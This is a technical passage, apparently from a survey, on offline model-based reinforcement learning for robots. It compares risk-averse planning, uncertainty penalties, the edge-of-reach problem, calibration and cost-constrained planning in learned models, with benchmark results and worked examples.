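Rigter and colleagues built 1R2R on the idea that a policy should avoid bad outcomes whether they come from a random environment or from an ignorant model. The algorithm trains seven networks, keeps the five that predict held-out data best, and treats them as equally likely versions of the environment. It then generates experience as follows:

1. Pick a recorded state as the starting point and let the current policy choose an action.
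2. Draw ten candidate next states from the five networks.
3. Rank the candidates with the learned value function, which estimates the return still to come.
4. Raise the probability of the worst candidates as CVaR prescribes. At level 0.5, the five worst get a probability of one fifth each and the other five get none.
5. Draw the next state from these new probabilities and store the transition.
6. Repeat from the new state until the rollout has one step or five, depending on the task.

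An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, then trains on equal parts simulated and recorded transitions. If one of the five networks predicts that the next step ends in a fall, an unmodified rollout falls at that step 20% of the time, and 1R2R at level 0.5 raises this to about 40%. If no network predicts a fall, none of the candidates falls, so 1R2R cannot make a fall more likely. The effect is also limited because 1R2R draws only ten candidates, so levels below 0.1 can only pick the worst of the ten every time.

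In a small example, risk aversion alone handles both kinds of uncertainty. Each attempt is a single action between −1 and 1. Without risk aversion, the best-scoring action is 1, which lies outside the data. Among the actions the data cover, 0.4 has the best average result, but its results vary widely. With CVaR at level 0.1, the algorithm chooses −0.35, which is well covered and has predictable results.

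For a simplified case, Rigter and colleagues derive how much this costs. Suppose the state is a single number, every network predicts a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_A$ (the aleatoric part), the networks' means are themselves normally distributed around $\mu_0$ with standard deviation $\sigma_E$ (the epistemic part), and the value changes by $K$ for each unit of the next state. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V(s')\big] = V(\mu_0) - \frac{|K|\sqrt{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_A^2}}{\alpha\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-\frac12\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\right)^2}$$

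where $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability α. The factor multiplying $|K|\sqrt{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_A^2}$ is 0.20 at level 0.9, 0.80 at level 0.5 and 1.75 at level 0.1.

Because the variances add under the square root, epistemic uncertainty adds less to the penalty when noise is high. With $K = 1$ and α = 0.1, epistemic uncertainty of 4 gives a penalty of 7 points on a calm stretch of the bridge. On a windy stretch with $\sigma_A = 10$, the wind alone gives a penalty of 17.5 points, and the same epistemic uncertainty adds only 1.4. Differences in epistemic uncertainty would therefore have little effect on a policy's choice between two equally windy routes. The formula also assumes that value changes smoothly with the next state, but value drops by 190 points within a centimetre at the edge of the bridge. Rigter and colleagues suggest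 weighting the two uncertainties separately in future work, which could help if the estimate of either one is poor.

1R2R uses dynamic CVaR, whose risk aversion compounds with every step, so Rigter and colleagues tried only the levels 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 during training. They evaluated the trained policies by static CVaR at level 0.1 (the "worst tenth" in the results below).

### Where 1R2R helps and where it fails

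In a currency exchange task, the agent must convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline while the rate moves at random. Waiting earns more on average but sometimes leaves the agent selling at a bad rate. The second task simulates a 1,000-day HIV treatment in which the agent sets the doses of two drugs whose effectiveness varies at random. Scores in the table are normalized so that 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the average return of an expert policy. CODAC is a risk-averse algorithm that learns the distribution of returns without a dynamics model.

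| Algorithm | Currency, worst tenth | Currency, average | HIV, worst tenth | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |

On currency exchange, risk aversion doubled the result in the worst tenth of attempts and lowered the average by about a fifth. The gain came from aversion to real randomness, since a single network, which has no ensemble disagreement to avoid, did almost as well. RAMBO is pessimistic about model error but does not penalize noise, and it matched 1R2R without risk aversion, so pessimism about the model did not protect against unlucky exchange rates.

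In the HIV experiments, by contrast, risk aversion raised the average along with the tail, and RAMBO scored nearly the same as 1R2R. Without risk aversion, some training runs became unstable and ended with very poor policies, so the benefit probably came from steadier training rather than a different attitude to risk.

1R2R did worst on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker pushed by random forces. On a dataset that mixed attempts by an expert with attempts by a half-trained policy, 1R2R scored 10.8 in its worst tenth of attempts when the forces were strong. TD3+BC, a risk-neutral algorithm that learns no model and stays close to the recorded actions, scored 60.2 in its worst tenth, which was higher than 1R2R's average of 49.9 over all attempts. With moderate forces, the worst-tenth scores were 34.8 for 1R2R and 68.4 for TD3+BC.

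Rigter and colleagues note that model-based methods tend to do worse on such mixed data, and that their Gaussian networks cannot represent an environment where an action can lead to one of several distinct results. More computation raised the score only slightly, from 10.8 to 11.5 with 15 networks instead of five, and to 12.3 with 50 candidates. When the data came from the whole learning history of the half-trained policy, 1R2R instead outperformed TD3+BC, scoring 46.0 to 29.9 under strong forces. This may be because a learner's early attempts include many ways of falling, which the model can then predict, while an expert's include few.

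### Too little and too much caution on a walking robot

MOPO's penalty strength λ has a narrow useful range, as Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) found in *Offline Robotic World Model* with the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Their system, RWM-O, is an offline version of the Robotic World Model. It has five output networks that share one recurrent network, which reads the last 32 steps, and $u$ is the variance among the five networks' mean predictions. Li and colleagues trained a walking policy in this model several times, with different values of λ.

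With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards inside the model, but on real dynamics the robot hit things it should not have touched or failed to walk at all. With λ at 2 or above, the policy stayed where the model was certain, and the robot stood in place or made small, ineffective movements. At λ = 1, the simulated reward rose steadily, uncertainty stayed under control, and the robot walked. A fourfold increase in λ was therefore enough to change the failure from collisions to near immobility. Simulated reward would not have revealed the right setting, because policies trained with too low a λ also scored well on it.

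Li and colleagues evaluated these policies on what they call real dynamics, but they report no such sweep of λ on the physical robot. They trained the model for their main settings on 6 million transitions, about 33 hours of motion, so the sweep probably ran in a physics simulator.

The hardware test used about one hour of recorded walking, or 180,000 transitions. The robot drew random speed commands, predicted where each would take it, and discarded any that led out of a marked rectangle. The resulting policy ran on the physical robot. According to the main text, the policy learned entirely from this recording, but according to the appendix, robot data alone did not make learning fully stable, partly because the recording lacked contact labels, such as whether a knee touches the ground. Simulated data can supply those labels, but producing it requires a physics simulator again.

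The recording came from an expert policy and contained no falls or collisions, so the model could not have learned what leads to a fall. The penalty worked by keeping the policy close to the recorded motions, during which the robot had never fallen. It does not account for dangers that arise within those motions, for example if the ground becomes icy.

### Are truncated rollouts to blame?

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dispute that these penalties work by correcting model error. If they did, a perfect model would make them unnecessary. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics of the benchmark tasks and kept everything else the same. Penalties based on model uncertainty then become zero, so all such methods reduce to the same procedure. The table shows normalized scores for MOBILE,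 a leading method of this type, and RAVL, the paper's proposed alternative.

| Task and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2D, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

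Their explanation begins with the way the value function learns. Each simulated transition from $s$ to $s'$ triggers the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

Each update corrects the value at $s$ on the assumption that the value at $s'$ is right. Suppose every recorded trip on the bridge turned back halfway, and each rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts five steps. The robot can get at most five steps past the halfway point, and only at the last step of a rollout. No simulated transition starts from that spot, so nothing corrects its value. If the network sets that value at 500, the updates pass 500 back along the bridge, though no real attempt can return more than 90, and the policy learns to head for the spot. An *edge-of-reach* state is one that rollouts can reach at their last step but that no policy can reach any earlier.

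Sims and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that this happens in practice. On the benchmark, the estimated values exploded. Predicted rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain this, but they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. The researchers also tested a simple task in which a point moves on a plane, with 30-step attempts and 10-step rollouts. The values exploded even with perfect dynamics, and the policy ignored the reward and moved towards an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. The problem disappeared when Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values for edge-of-reach states only, which were 0.4% of the states in training.

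In their account, uncertainty penalties work by accident. Ensembles of dynamics models disagree most far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so penalizing disagreement lowers the inflated values there. RAVL lowers these values directly by training an ensemble of value functions and using the lowest estimate in each update. The value functions disagree most about states whose values have never been updated.

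The edge-of-reach analysis identifies a gap between MOPO's theory and its practice. The lower-bound proof sums penalized rewards over a complete rollout, while the algorithm cuts the rollout short and estimates the remaining return with a learned value function that the proof does not cover. The analysis also suggests another explanation for 1R2R's results. When Rigter and colleagues removed the risk aversion, the value function diverged on several benchmark tasks without noise, which they attribute to the policy leaving the region covered by the data. Their rollouts last only one to five steps, so edge-of-reach states could also explain the divergence.

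Model error can still cause problems. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models of the standard benchmarks are very accurate, which lets the edge-of-reach problem dominate. They treat model error as a separate problem and suggest combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty where model error is significant. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, which made fireballs vanish, trained on whole simulated games, so cut-off rollouts cannot explain its failure. Cut-off rollouts do not easily explain the ANYmal result either, because the model's predicted rewards were themselves misleadingly high. RAVL's pessimism also covers only states outside the reach of the rollouts. If the model leaves out a slippery stretch that the rollouts cross routinely, nothing would make the value functions disagree about it.

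### The case against explicit conservatism

NEUBAY, the long-rollout algorithm that Ni and colleagues first presented in December 2025, goes further and drops the uncertainty penalty. They argue that a penalty prevents an agent from discovering that an unfamiliar action is good. In their example, an agent chooses between two slot machines, one that pays out half the time and one that never appears in the data. The ensemble's predictions vary about ten times as much for the second machine, so an agent with a large enough penalty plays the first one forever. An agent that instead maximizes its average return over all the ensemble's guesses, and remembers what it has seen, tries the second machine a few times and keeps whichever is better. If the second machine is worse, the agent loses little reward over 100 plays.

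NEUBAY's objective averages over the plausible models, whereas robust planning uses the worst one. CVaR over models lies between the two. Suppose four of five networks predict a safe crossing of the bridge, worth 90, and one predicts a fall, worth −100. The average is 52, the worst case is −100, and the CVaR at level 0.4, which averages the worst two predictions, is −5.

The slot machines leave out irreversible harm, which was also the objection to RAZER's exploration bonus. An agent that can still collect data somewhere harmless can use COPlanner, developed by Xiyao Wang and colleagues (2023). COPlanner looks several steps ahead and estimates the uncertainty it will encounter. It penalizes that uncertainty when generating simulated experience and rewards it when exploring the real environment. The policy then avoids learning from doubtful predictions while the agent gathers data to resolve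 the uncertainty.

NEUBAY's average score is close to that of the best conservative methods in some benchmark groups and well below it in others. It averaged 80.1 on 12 simulated running and walking tasks, where the best conservative method averaged 83.6, and 28.8 against 64.9 on six mazes that a simulated ant must cross. Its results also varied with the type of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage and on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, but on only 3 of 15 datasets in which reasonably good policies had produced a narrow range of experience. Data from a robot that engineers kept away from dangerous situations would usually fall into that last group.

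Results with NEUBAY support the claim of Sims and colleagues that inflated values are a central problem. NEUBAY normally stops a rollout only when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. When Ni and colleagues lowered the cutoff to the 90th percentile of disagreement, the average score on the running and walking tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The model's accuracy also mattered. In their half-cheetah test, predicted states diverged after about ten steps unless the networks included *layer normalization*, which keeps their internal signals at a fixed scale. NEUBAY uses the learned value at the point where a rollout stops, whereas MOReL assigns a bad outcome there.

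Ni and colleagues also tested NEUBAY with a penalty added, scaled so that λ = 1 subtracts one point of reward for average disagreement. On the running and walking tasks, the average score was 79.8 at λ = 0.04 and 80.4 at λ = 0.2, about the same as without a penalty. It dropped to 57.4 at λ = 5. The effect varied widely between tasks. On data from a half-trained policy for the one-legged hopper, the best penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On the ant mazes, every penalty made the results much worse.

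For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty, but the datasets that benefited from it each needed a different λ. They tuned NEUBAY's other settings by running the trained policies in the true environment, as is common on these benchmarks, and Rigter and colleagues chose 1R2R's risk level and rollout length the same way. Engineers who use offline learning because trials are dangerous cannot do this. They would have to choose λ using only the recorded data and the model, and on ANYmal the model gave high scores to the policies that crashed.

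## Whether uncertainty estimates detect the errors that matter

MOPO's lower bound fails wherever the penalty $u(s,a)$ understates the model's true error, so a penalty protects the planner only if it is high where the model is wrong. Designers have to compute the penalty from the networks or the data, and there are several ways to do this.

### What each formula measures

Suppose the model predicts one number, the robot's sideways drift over the next second. Network $i$ of $N$ predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. Three common penalties use the ensemble:

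- the largest predicted spread (MOPO): $\max_i \sigma_i$
- the largest gap between means (MOReL): $\max_{i,j} |\mu_i - \mu_j|$
- the total standard deviation: $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2}$

The expression under the root adds together the aleatoric and epistemic variances that PETS separates. A fourth penalty needs no ensemble. It is the average distance from $(s,a)$ to the $k$ most similar state-action pairs in the dataset:

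$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \mathrm{NN}_k(s,a)} d\big((s,a),(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

The table applies the four penalties to three invented stretches of the bridge, in centimetres. On the calm stretch, the five networks predict mean drifts of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

| Stretch | Largest spread | Largest gap | Total standard deviation | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windy, often visited, all networks right | 2 | 0 | 2 | small |
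| Calm, rarely visited, networks disagree | 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | large |
| Icy, never visited, all networks wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | large |

The largest spread and the total standard deviation are higher on the windy stretch than on the calm one, even though the model is right about the wind. A designer may still want to penalize wind, but the penalty then no longer measures model error. The gap between means distinguishes wind from ignorance, but it is zero on the ice. Only the distance flags the ice, and it would be just as large on a dry plank that the robot had never visited.

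### When the networks agree and are wrong

A planner that penalizes disagreement can end up in four situations:

| | Small true error | Large true error |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | It avoids a place it could have predicted well and loses some return | It avoids a place where the predictions would have misled it |
| Low disagreement | It relies on correct predictions | It relies on wrong predictions |

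Large prediction errors are most dangerous when the networks agree, because the planner has no sign that the disaster or safety they predict isn't real. Taking CVaR over the networks doesn't help, since the worst network makes nearly the same prediction as the best.

A penalty can even push the planner towards a place where the networks agree but are wrong, as CVaR did with plan D. Suppose the model scores a sound bridge at 95 and an icy one at 90. Without a penalty, the planner takes the sound bridge. If the networks disagree about the sound bridge but agree about the icy one, a 10-point penalty for disagreement lowers the sound bridge's score to 85, and the planner takes the icy one.

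### Comparing penalties with the true error

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the penalties with the true prediction error on half-cheetah and hopper. In one test, they trained networks on one dataset and evaluated them on data that other policies had collected. In the other, which targeted model exploitation, they trained policies in the model with no penalty, picked the five whose predicted return most exceeded their real return, and replayed their simulated states and actions in the true simulator. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the penalty ranks the predictions exactly by their errors and 0 means no relation.

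| Penalty | Half-cheetah, other data | Half-cheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest spread | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The last row measures how much the networks differ in the probability they give to a sampled next state. The simple penalties worked surprisingly well. On half-cheetah, however, all three dropped by about 0.2 when the states came from policies that had exploited the model, which are the states the penalty is meant to catch.

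Errors jumped at some steps of a rollout instead of growing steadily, and the rollout often recovered afterwards. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested how well the penalties detect these spikes. The total standard deviation was higher at a spike than at an ordinary step 90% of the time when spikes were the largest 10% of errors, and 93% of the time when they were the largest 1%. For detecting the steps farthest from the recorded data, the corresponding figures were 79% and 90%. Uncertainty thus tracked dynamics error better than distribution shift, though only slightly better for the most extreme 1%. It probably tracked distribution shift less well because of *feature collapse*, in which a network maps inputs that are far apart to nearly the same internal representation. Lu and colleagues see a possible benefit, since a policy can then learn from predictions that are far from the data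 but accurate.

False alarms matter more when a planner must account for rare events. For the largest 1% of errors, the *average precision* of the total standard deviation was 0.25, meaning that, averaged over detection thresholds, only about one alarm in four was real. The 93% figure does not reflect this because ordinary steps outnumber spikes by 99 to 1. The tests also scored the error in the whole next state, although a centimetre of drift matters only at the edge of the bridge. The simulated environments were deterministic, so the tests could not show whether a penalty distinguishes noise from the model's lack of knowledge.

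An uncertainty estimate can rank errors well and still give too small a penalty. Dividing $u$ by ten everywhere leaves the rank correlation unchanged but can break MOPO's lower bound. Estimates that take a maximum over the networks grow with the number of networks, so a penalty weight tuned for five networks may be wrong for ten. When Lu and colleagues tuned the settings for each dataset, the best weights ranged from 0.21 to 39.

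### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, report that uncertainty estimates were inaccurate in some offline problems, especially when the policy had to generalize to behaviour missing from the data. Their algorithm drops the estimate and lowers the learned values of simulated state-action pairs instead. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the share of simulated experience at a pair, $d(s,a)$ its share of the recorded data, and $f$ the fraction of recorded data in the training mix. With $y$ as the usual update target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, COMBO minimizes

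$$\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[Q] - \mathbb{E}_{d}[Q]\big) + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}\big[(Q - y)^2\big]$$

If every pair had its own entry in a table, setting the derivative to zero would give

$$Q(s,a) = y - \beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{f\,d(s,a) + (1-f)\,\rho(s,a)}$$

With $f = 0.5$, COMBO lowers the value of a state-action pair that never occurs in the data by $2\beta$ at each update, and doesn't penalize a pair that is equally common in the data and the model's rollouts. The penalty for an unseen pair is the same whether the model is right or wrong about it. COMBO therefore avoids relying on a misleading uncertainty estimate, but it can't distinguish an icy plank from a dry one if the robot has visited neither.

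Yu and colleagues report that their method, COMBO, scored highest on 9 of 12 standard locomotion datasets. Lu and colleagues reply that this advantage might come from implementation details rather than from other methods' bad uncertainty estimates, and they reached a similar average score by tuning uncertainty penalties (65.2 against 64.1). The disagreement is partly about whether tuning may use the true environment. Lu and colleagues measured performance there to tune their penalties, while Yu and colleagues chose COMBO's settings using only recorded data and the model.

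### Calibrated probabilities

A different approach is to correct the probabilities the model predicts. A model is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a correction step to the ordinary training loop:

1. Collect new transitions with the current planner.
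2. Split the data into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Train the dynamics model on the training set.
4. Compare its predicted probabilities with the frequencies in the calibration set, and fit a function that maps one to the other.

If the real outcome falls below the model's predicted 10% point a quarter of the time, recalibration relabels that point as the 25% point. This helps risk-averse planning because an overconfident model puts too little probability in the tails. On the half-cheetah task, the recalibrated system reached leading performance with half as many samples as PETS.

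Malik and colleagues prove that, for discrete environments, a policy has the same expected value under a calibrated model as in reality. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated over the states the policy visits, but those states change when a planner changes its plan. Suppose a robot records 990 steps in the middle of a bridge without a slip, and 10 steps near the edge with five slips. A model that predicts a 0.5% chance of a slip everywhere is perfectly calibrated on these data. If the planner then switches to the edge to save time, the model still predicts a slip on 0.5% of steps, but the robot slips on about half of them.

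Malik and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts must be *sharp* as well as calibrated, with probabilities close to 0 or 1 where the outcome is predictable. Their loop can correct a bad forecast at the edge of its data because it collects new data after every round of planning, which an offline planner cannot do. Even for well-covered states, a calibration set of 1,000 transitions contains only about one event with a probability of 0.1%, too few to check the far tail.

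### Why networks share their errors

PETS resamples the recorded transitions for each of its five networks, so if the record contains one slip, each network's dataset has about a 37% chance of omitting it. The chance that some networks train on the slip and others don't is then 89%, so they may well disagree about it, which would show that the evidence for slips is thin. If the record contains no slip, all five datasets omit it, and resampling cannot reveal that slips are possible.

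The networks usually also share an architecture and training procedure, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. They tend to extend a trend smoothly past the last recorded point. If drift rose in proportion to speed in every recorded trip, all five will probably predict a proportional rise at higher speeds, including the speed at which the wheels lose their grip.

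*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) tested ensembles of five image classifiers on familiar and shifted images. The networks disagreed more on the shifted images, but among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain on average, disagreement hardly differed between familiar and shifted ones. The extra disagreement therefore reflected uncertainty already present in the single networks' predictions. Dynamics models may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to treat ensemble disagreement as an independent check.

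Training large networks to disagree more can backfire. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes how a term that rewards diversity pushes all predictions apart, including the correct ones, so each network may become less accurate.

### How the search finds agreement

A planner that minimizes disagreement favors plans on which the networks agree, whatever the reason. Suppose that the networks predict all plans outside the training data badly, and that they agree by chance on one such plan in ten, independently of the others. If the planner considers one of these plans, there is a 10% chance that the networks agree on it. With ten plans, the chance that they agree on at least one is 65%, and with 400 it is practically certain. Considering more plans therefore makes the planner more likely to choose one whose penalty is misleadingly low, which is the optimizer's curse applied to the penalty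 instead of the predicted return.

*Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (Suh, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a related problem for planners that follow gradients. Suppose two networks predict the drift $x$ metres beyond the last recorded plank, one as $x$ centimetres and the other as $x^2$ centimetres. They agree at the last plank, where $x = 0$, and again at $x = 1$. A planner that starts at 1.5 metres and moves to reduce the gap between them stops at 1 metre, where they agree but there is no data nearby. With more networks, exact agreement away from the data is rarer, but the variance can still have low points there.

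In a simulated pole-balancing task, Suh and colleagues eventually got better results by minimizing ensemble uncertainty with the cross-entropy method than with gradient descent. They take this as a sign that gradient descent got stuck in local minima, which random sampling can escape.

### Distance and density

Suh and colleagues replace disagreement with a smoothed distance to the data. With $x$ now standing for a whole state-action pair and $x_i$ for the recorded pairs,

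$$d_\sigma(x)^2 = -\sigma^2 \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + C$$

The smoothed distance is close to the distance to the nearest recorded point when σ is small, and blends many points together when σ is large. Gradient descent on it provably ends at a recorded point as σ shrinks to zero. Computing the smoothed distance requires going through the entire dataset, so a network learns to output its gradient instead. Up to a constant and a scale factor, the smoothed distance equals the negative log-density of the data after adding Gaussian noise. The gradient of a log-density is called the *score*. Training adds noise to recorded pairs and teaches the network the direction back to the original pairs.

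Distance also gives a simple bound on the model's error. If the error changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the error at $x$ is at most the error at the nearest recorded point plus $L$ times the distance to that point. $L$ is hard to find. Suh and colleagues propose estimating it from how fast the error changes between recorded points, but this estimate is too low if the error jumps outside the data, for example at the edge of an icy patch. In their one-dimensional comparison, every uncertainty measure, including theirs, underestimated the true error somewhere.

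The result also depends on how distance is measured. Two positions 5 centimetres apart on either side of the bridge's edge are close in ordinary distance, though only one leads to a fall. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reject ordinary distance for this kind of reason, and also find it unreliable between a model's compressed states. They measure the shortest path between two points by how much the predicted next state changes along it. This puts the two positions far apart if the model has learned that the edge matters. If the model wrongly predicts the same next state on both sides, the two positions will still count as close.

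Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, train a separate network to output a certainty between 0 and 1. They train it to give values near 1 for recorded state-action pairs and lower values for random actions in recorded states. The algorithm lowers the value of uncertain actions and cuts off rollouts that stray too far from the recorded data, so it can use one dynamics model instead of an ensemble. But the network never trains on unfamiliar states, and Srinivasan and Knottenbelt warn that it extrapolates poorly to them, which is partly why they cut rollouts short.

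All these methods measure how familiar a state is, not how accurate the model is there. They penalize a dry, unvisited plank even if the model predicts it perfectly. They also miss errors in familiar states, such as when a plank the robot has crossed a thousand times has a crack that its sensors don't register.

### Tests on latent and video models

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that predict physical quantities such as joint angles. Agents that learn from camera images usually predict a compressed *latent* state instead. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested ensemble disagreement in the type of latent model behind Dreamer, a widely used family of agents. They trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state on four simulated control tasks. They then ran 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, and repeated the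 actions in the true simulator to measure the error in body position.

Disagreement started high in rollouts from unfamiliar states and quickly fell to the level of familiar ones, while the position error kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor* effect, in which the latent model pulls rollouts towards regions with plenty of training data. On the bridge, a simulated robot that starts near the edge might drift back to the middle because most recorded trips were there. The networks would then agree with each other even though the real robot is elsewhere. The model also systematically overestimated rewards along these rollouts, so a tail-weighted planner would compute both a better tail and a smaller penalty than it should. The evidence for the attractor comes from plots of selected rollouts, and Berger and colleagues call it an observation, not a definitive finding.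 The gap between disagreement and error was measured over 500 rollouts per setting.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that how well disagreement between models predicts their error depends on the actions. For five separately trained predictors of a simulated runner, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task. With random actions it was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Disagreement may therefore miss errors early in a sampling planner's search, when the candidate actions are often random.

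Adding distance from the training data to disagreement did not reliably improve the ranking of errors. An equal mix of the two ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone on the original predictors, but slightly worse when Vakalis applied it to two other families of model (0.756 against 0.776 in one, and 0.388 against 0.417 in the other).

An uncertainty estimate that ranks overall latent error well can still miss errors in the quantity the task depends on. In another of Vakalis' tests, on three models of the runner, the predicted change in the latent state after an action pointed in roughly the right direction overall. But the part that encoded running speed, which the task depended on, pointed almost at right angles to the real change and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Predicting that the action had no effect on speed would have been more accurate. A model could likewise misjudge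 the distance to a cliff while its total error looked small.

Work on video models is at an earlier stage. In *How Confident are Video Models?*, Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025) present what they believe is the first method for measuring the uncertainty of text-to-video models. They test whether its confidence falls as errors rise. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) trains a video model to predict its own confidence for each small region of the image. In videos of robot manipulation, its confidence maps marked hallucinated regions as uncertain. This is more useful to a planner than one score per video, because a vanished obstacle may occupy only a few regions. But the model learns its confidence from recorded video, so it faces the same problem as the other estimates once a plan goes beyond the training data. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) calls for future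 research on estimates that need little computation and have guarantees both inside and outside the training distribution.

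## Safety constraints checked inside a learned model

A designer can limit the safety cost and let the planner maximize reward within that limit, instead of reducing the reward for uncertain steps. A model-based planner checks the limit in simulation, so errors in the model affect which plans it allows.

### Reward under a cost limit

The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a limit $C$:

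$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le C$$

Suppose the ravine robot's cost is 1 for a fall, which ends the attempt, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected cost is the probability of a fall, so $C = 0.02$ allows a fall in 2% of crossings. Discounting loosens the limit because, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall after 100 steps counts as only 0.37. The same limit then allows falls at that point in about 5.5% of crossings. The limit also applies only to the average, so a limit of 25 brief obstacle contacts per attempt allows 25 contacts in every attempt, or 1,000 in one attempt out of 40 and none in the rest.

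Many algorithms enforce the limit by charging a price λ for cost, which is the *Lagrangian* method:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - C\big)$$

The algorithm raises λ while the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it while the cost stays below. A decision-time planner can use the *constrained cross-entropy method* instead:

1. Sample candidate plans and simulate the reward and cost of each.
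2. If enough candidates stay under the limit, keep those among them with the highest reward.
3. Otherwise, keep the candidates with the lowest cost.
4. Draw new candidates close to the ones kept, and repeat.

Because of step 3, the planner still acts when none of its plans meets the limit.

Even a simple model error can let a plan meet the limit in the model and break it in reality. Suppose a robot is more likely to fall the faster it moves, and the model predicts half the true chance at every speed. The planner speeds up until the simulated chance reaches the limit of 2%, when the real chance is 4%. A planner that maximizes reward tends to use up the whole limit, which leaves no margin for an underestimate. If the model doubled the chance instead, the robot would only lose time, crossing at a real risk of 1%. Comparing many plans makes the problem worse through the optimizer's curse, because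 plans whose risk the model underestimates are more likely to pass the check.

### CAP: adding the model's error to the cost

In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ma, Bastani and colleagues tested planning with a safety limit on half-cheetah, a simulated runner whose speed counted as the cost. They set the limit at 152, half the cost of an expert trained without a limit. A planner that checked the limit in its learned model broke it in 80 of 100 training episodes and ended training with a real cost of 198. Their method, CAP, increases the predicted cost before checking it against the limit.

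The increase comes from the *cost simulation lemma*. Its proof follows the same steps as the one for MOPO's reward penalty. Let $d(s,a)$ be the total variation distance between the real and predicted next-state distributions, and let $B_c$ be the highest expected future cost from any state. Then

$$J_c(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat T}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \gamma B_c\, d(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

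The left-hand side is the real cost, and the right-hand side averages over states that the policy visits in the model. If the planner replaces the unknown $d$ with an estimate $u$ that is never smaller than $d$, every plan whose inflated cost stays within $C$ also meets the limit in reality. On the bridge, $B_c$ is 1 because the robot can fall only once. Ignoring discounting, a $u$ of 0.0001 on each of 100 steps adds 1 percentage point to the estimated chance of a fall. A $u$ of 0.001 adds 10 points, so a 2% limit rules out the bridge even if the simulated robot never falls.

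In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the planner can calculate a suitable $u$ from the number of times $n(s,a)$ that it has tried each action in each state:

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4K|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}}$$

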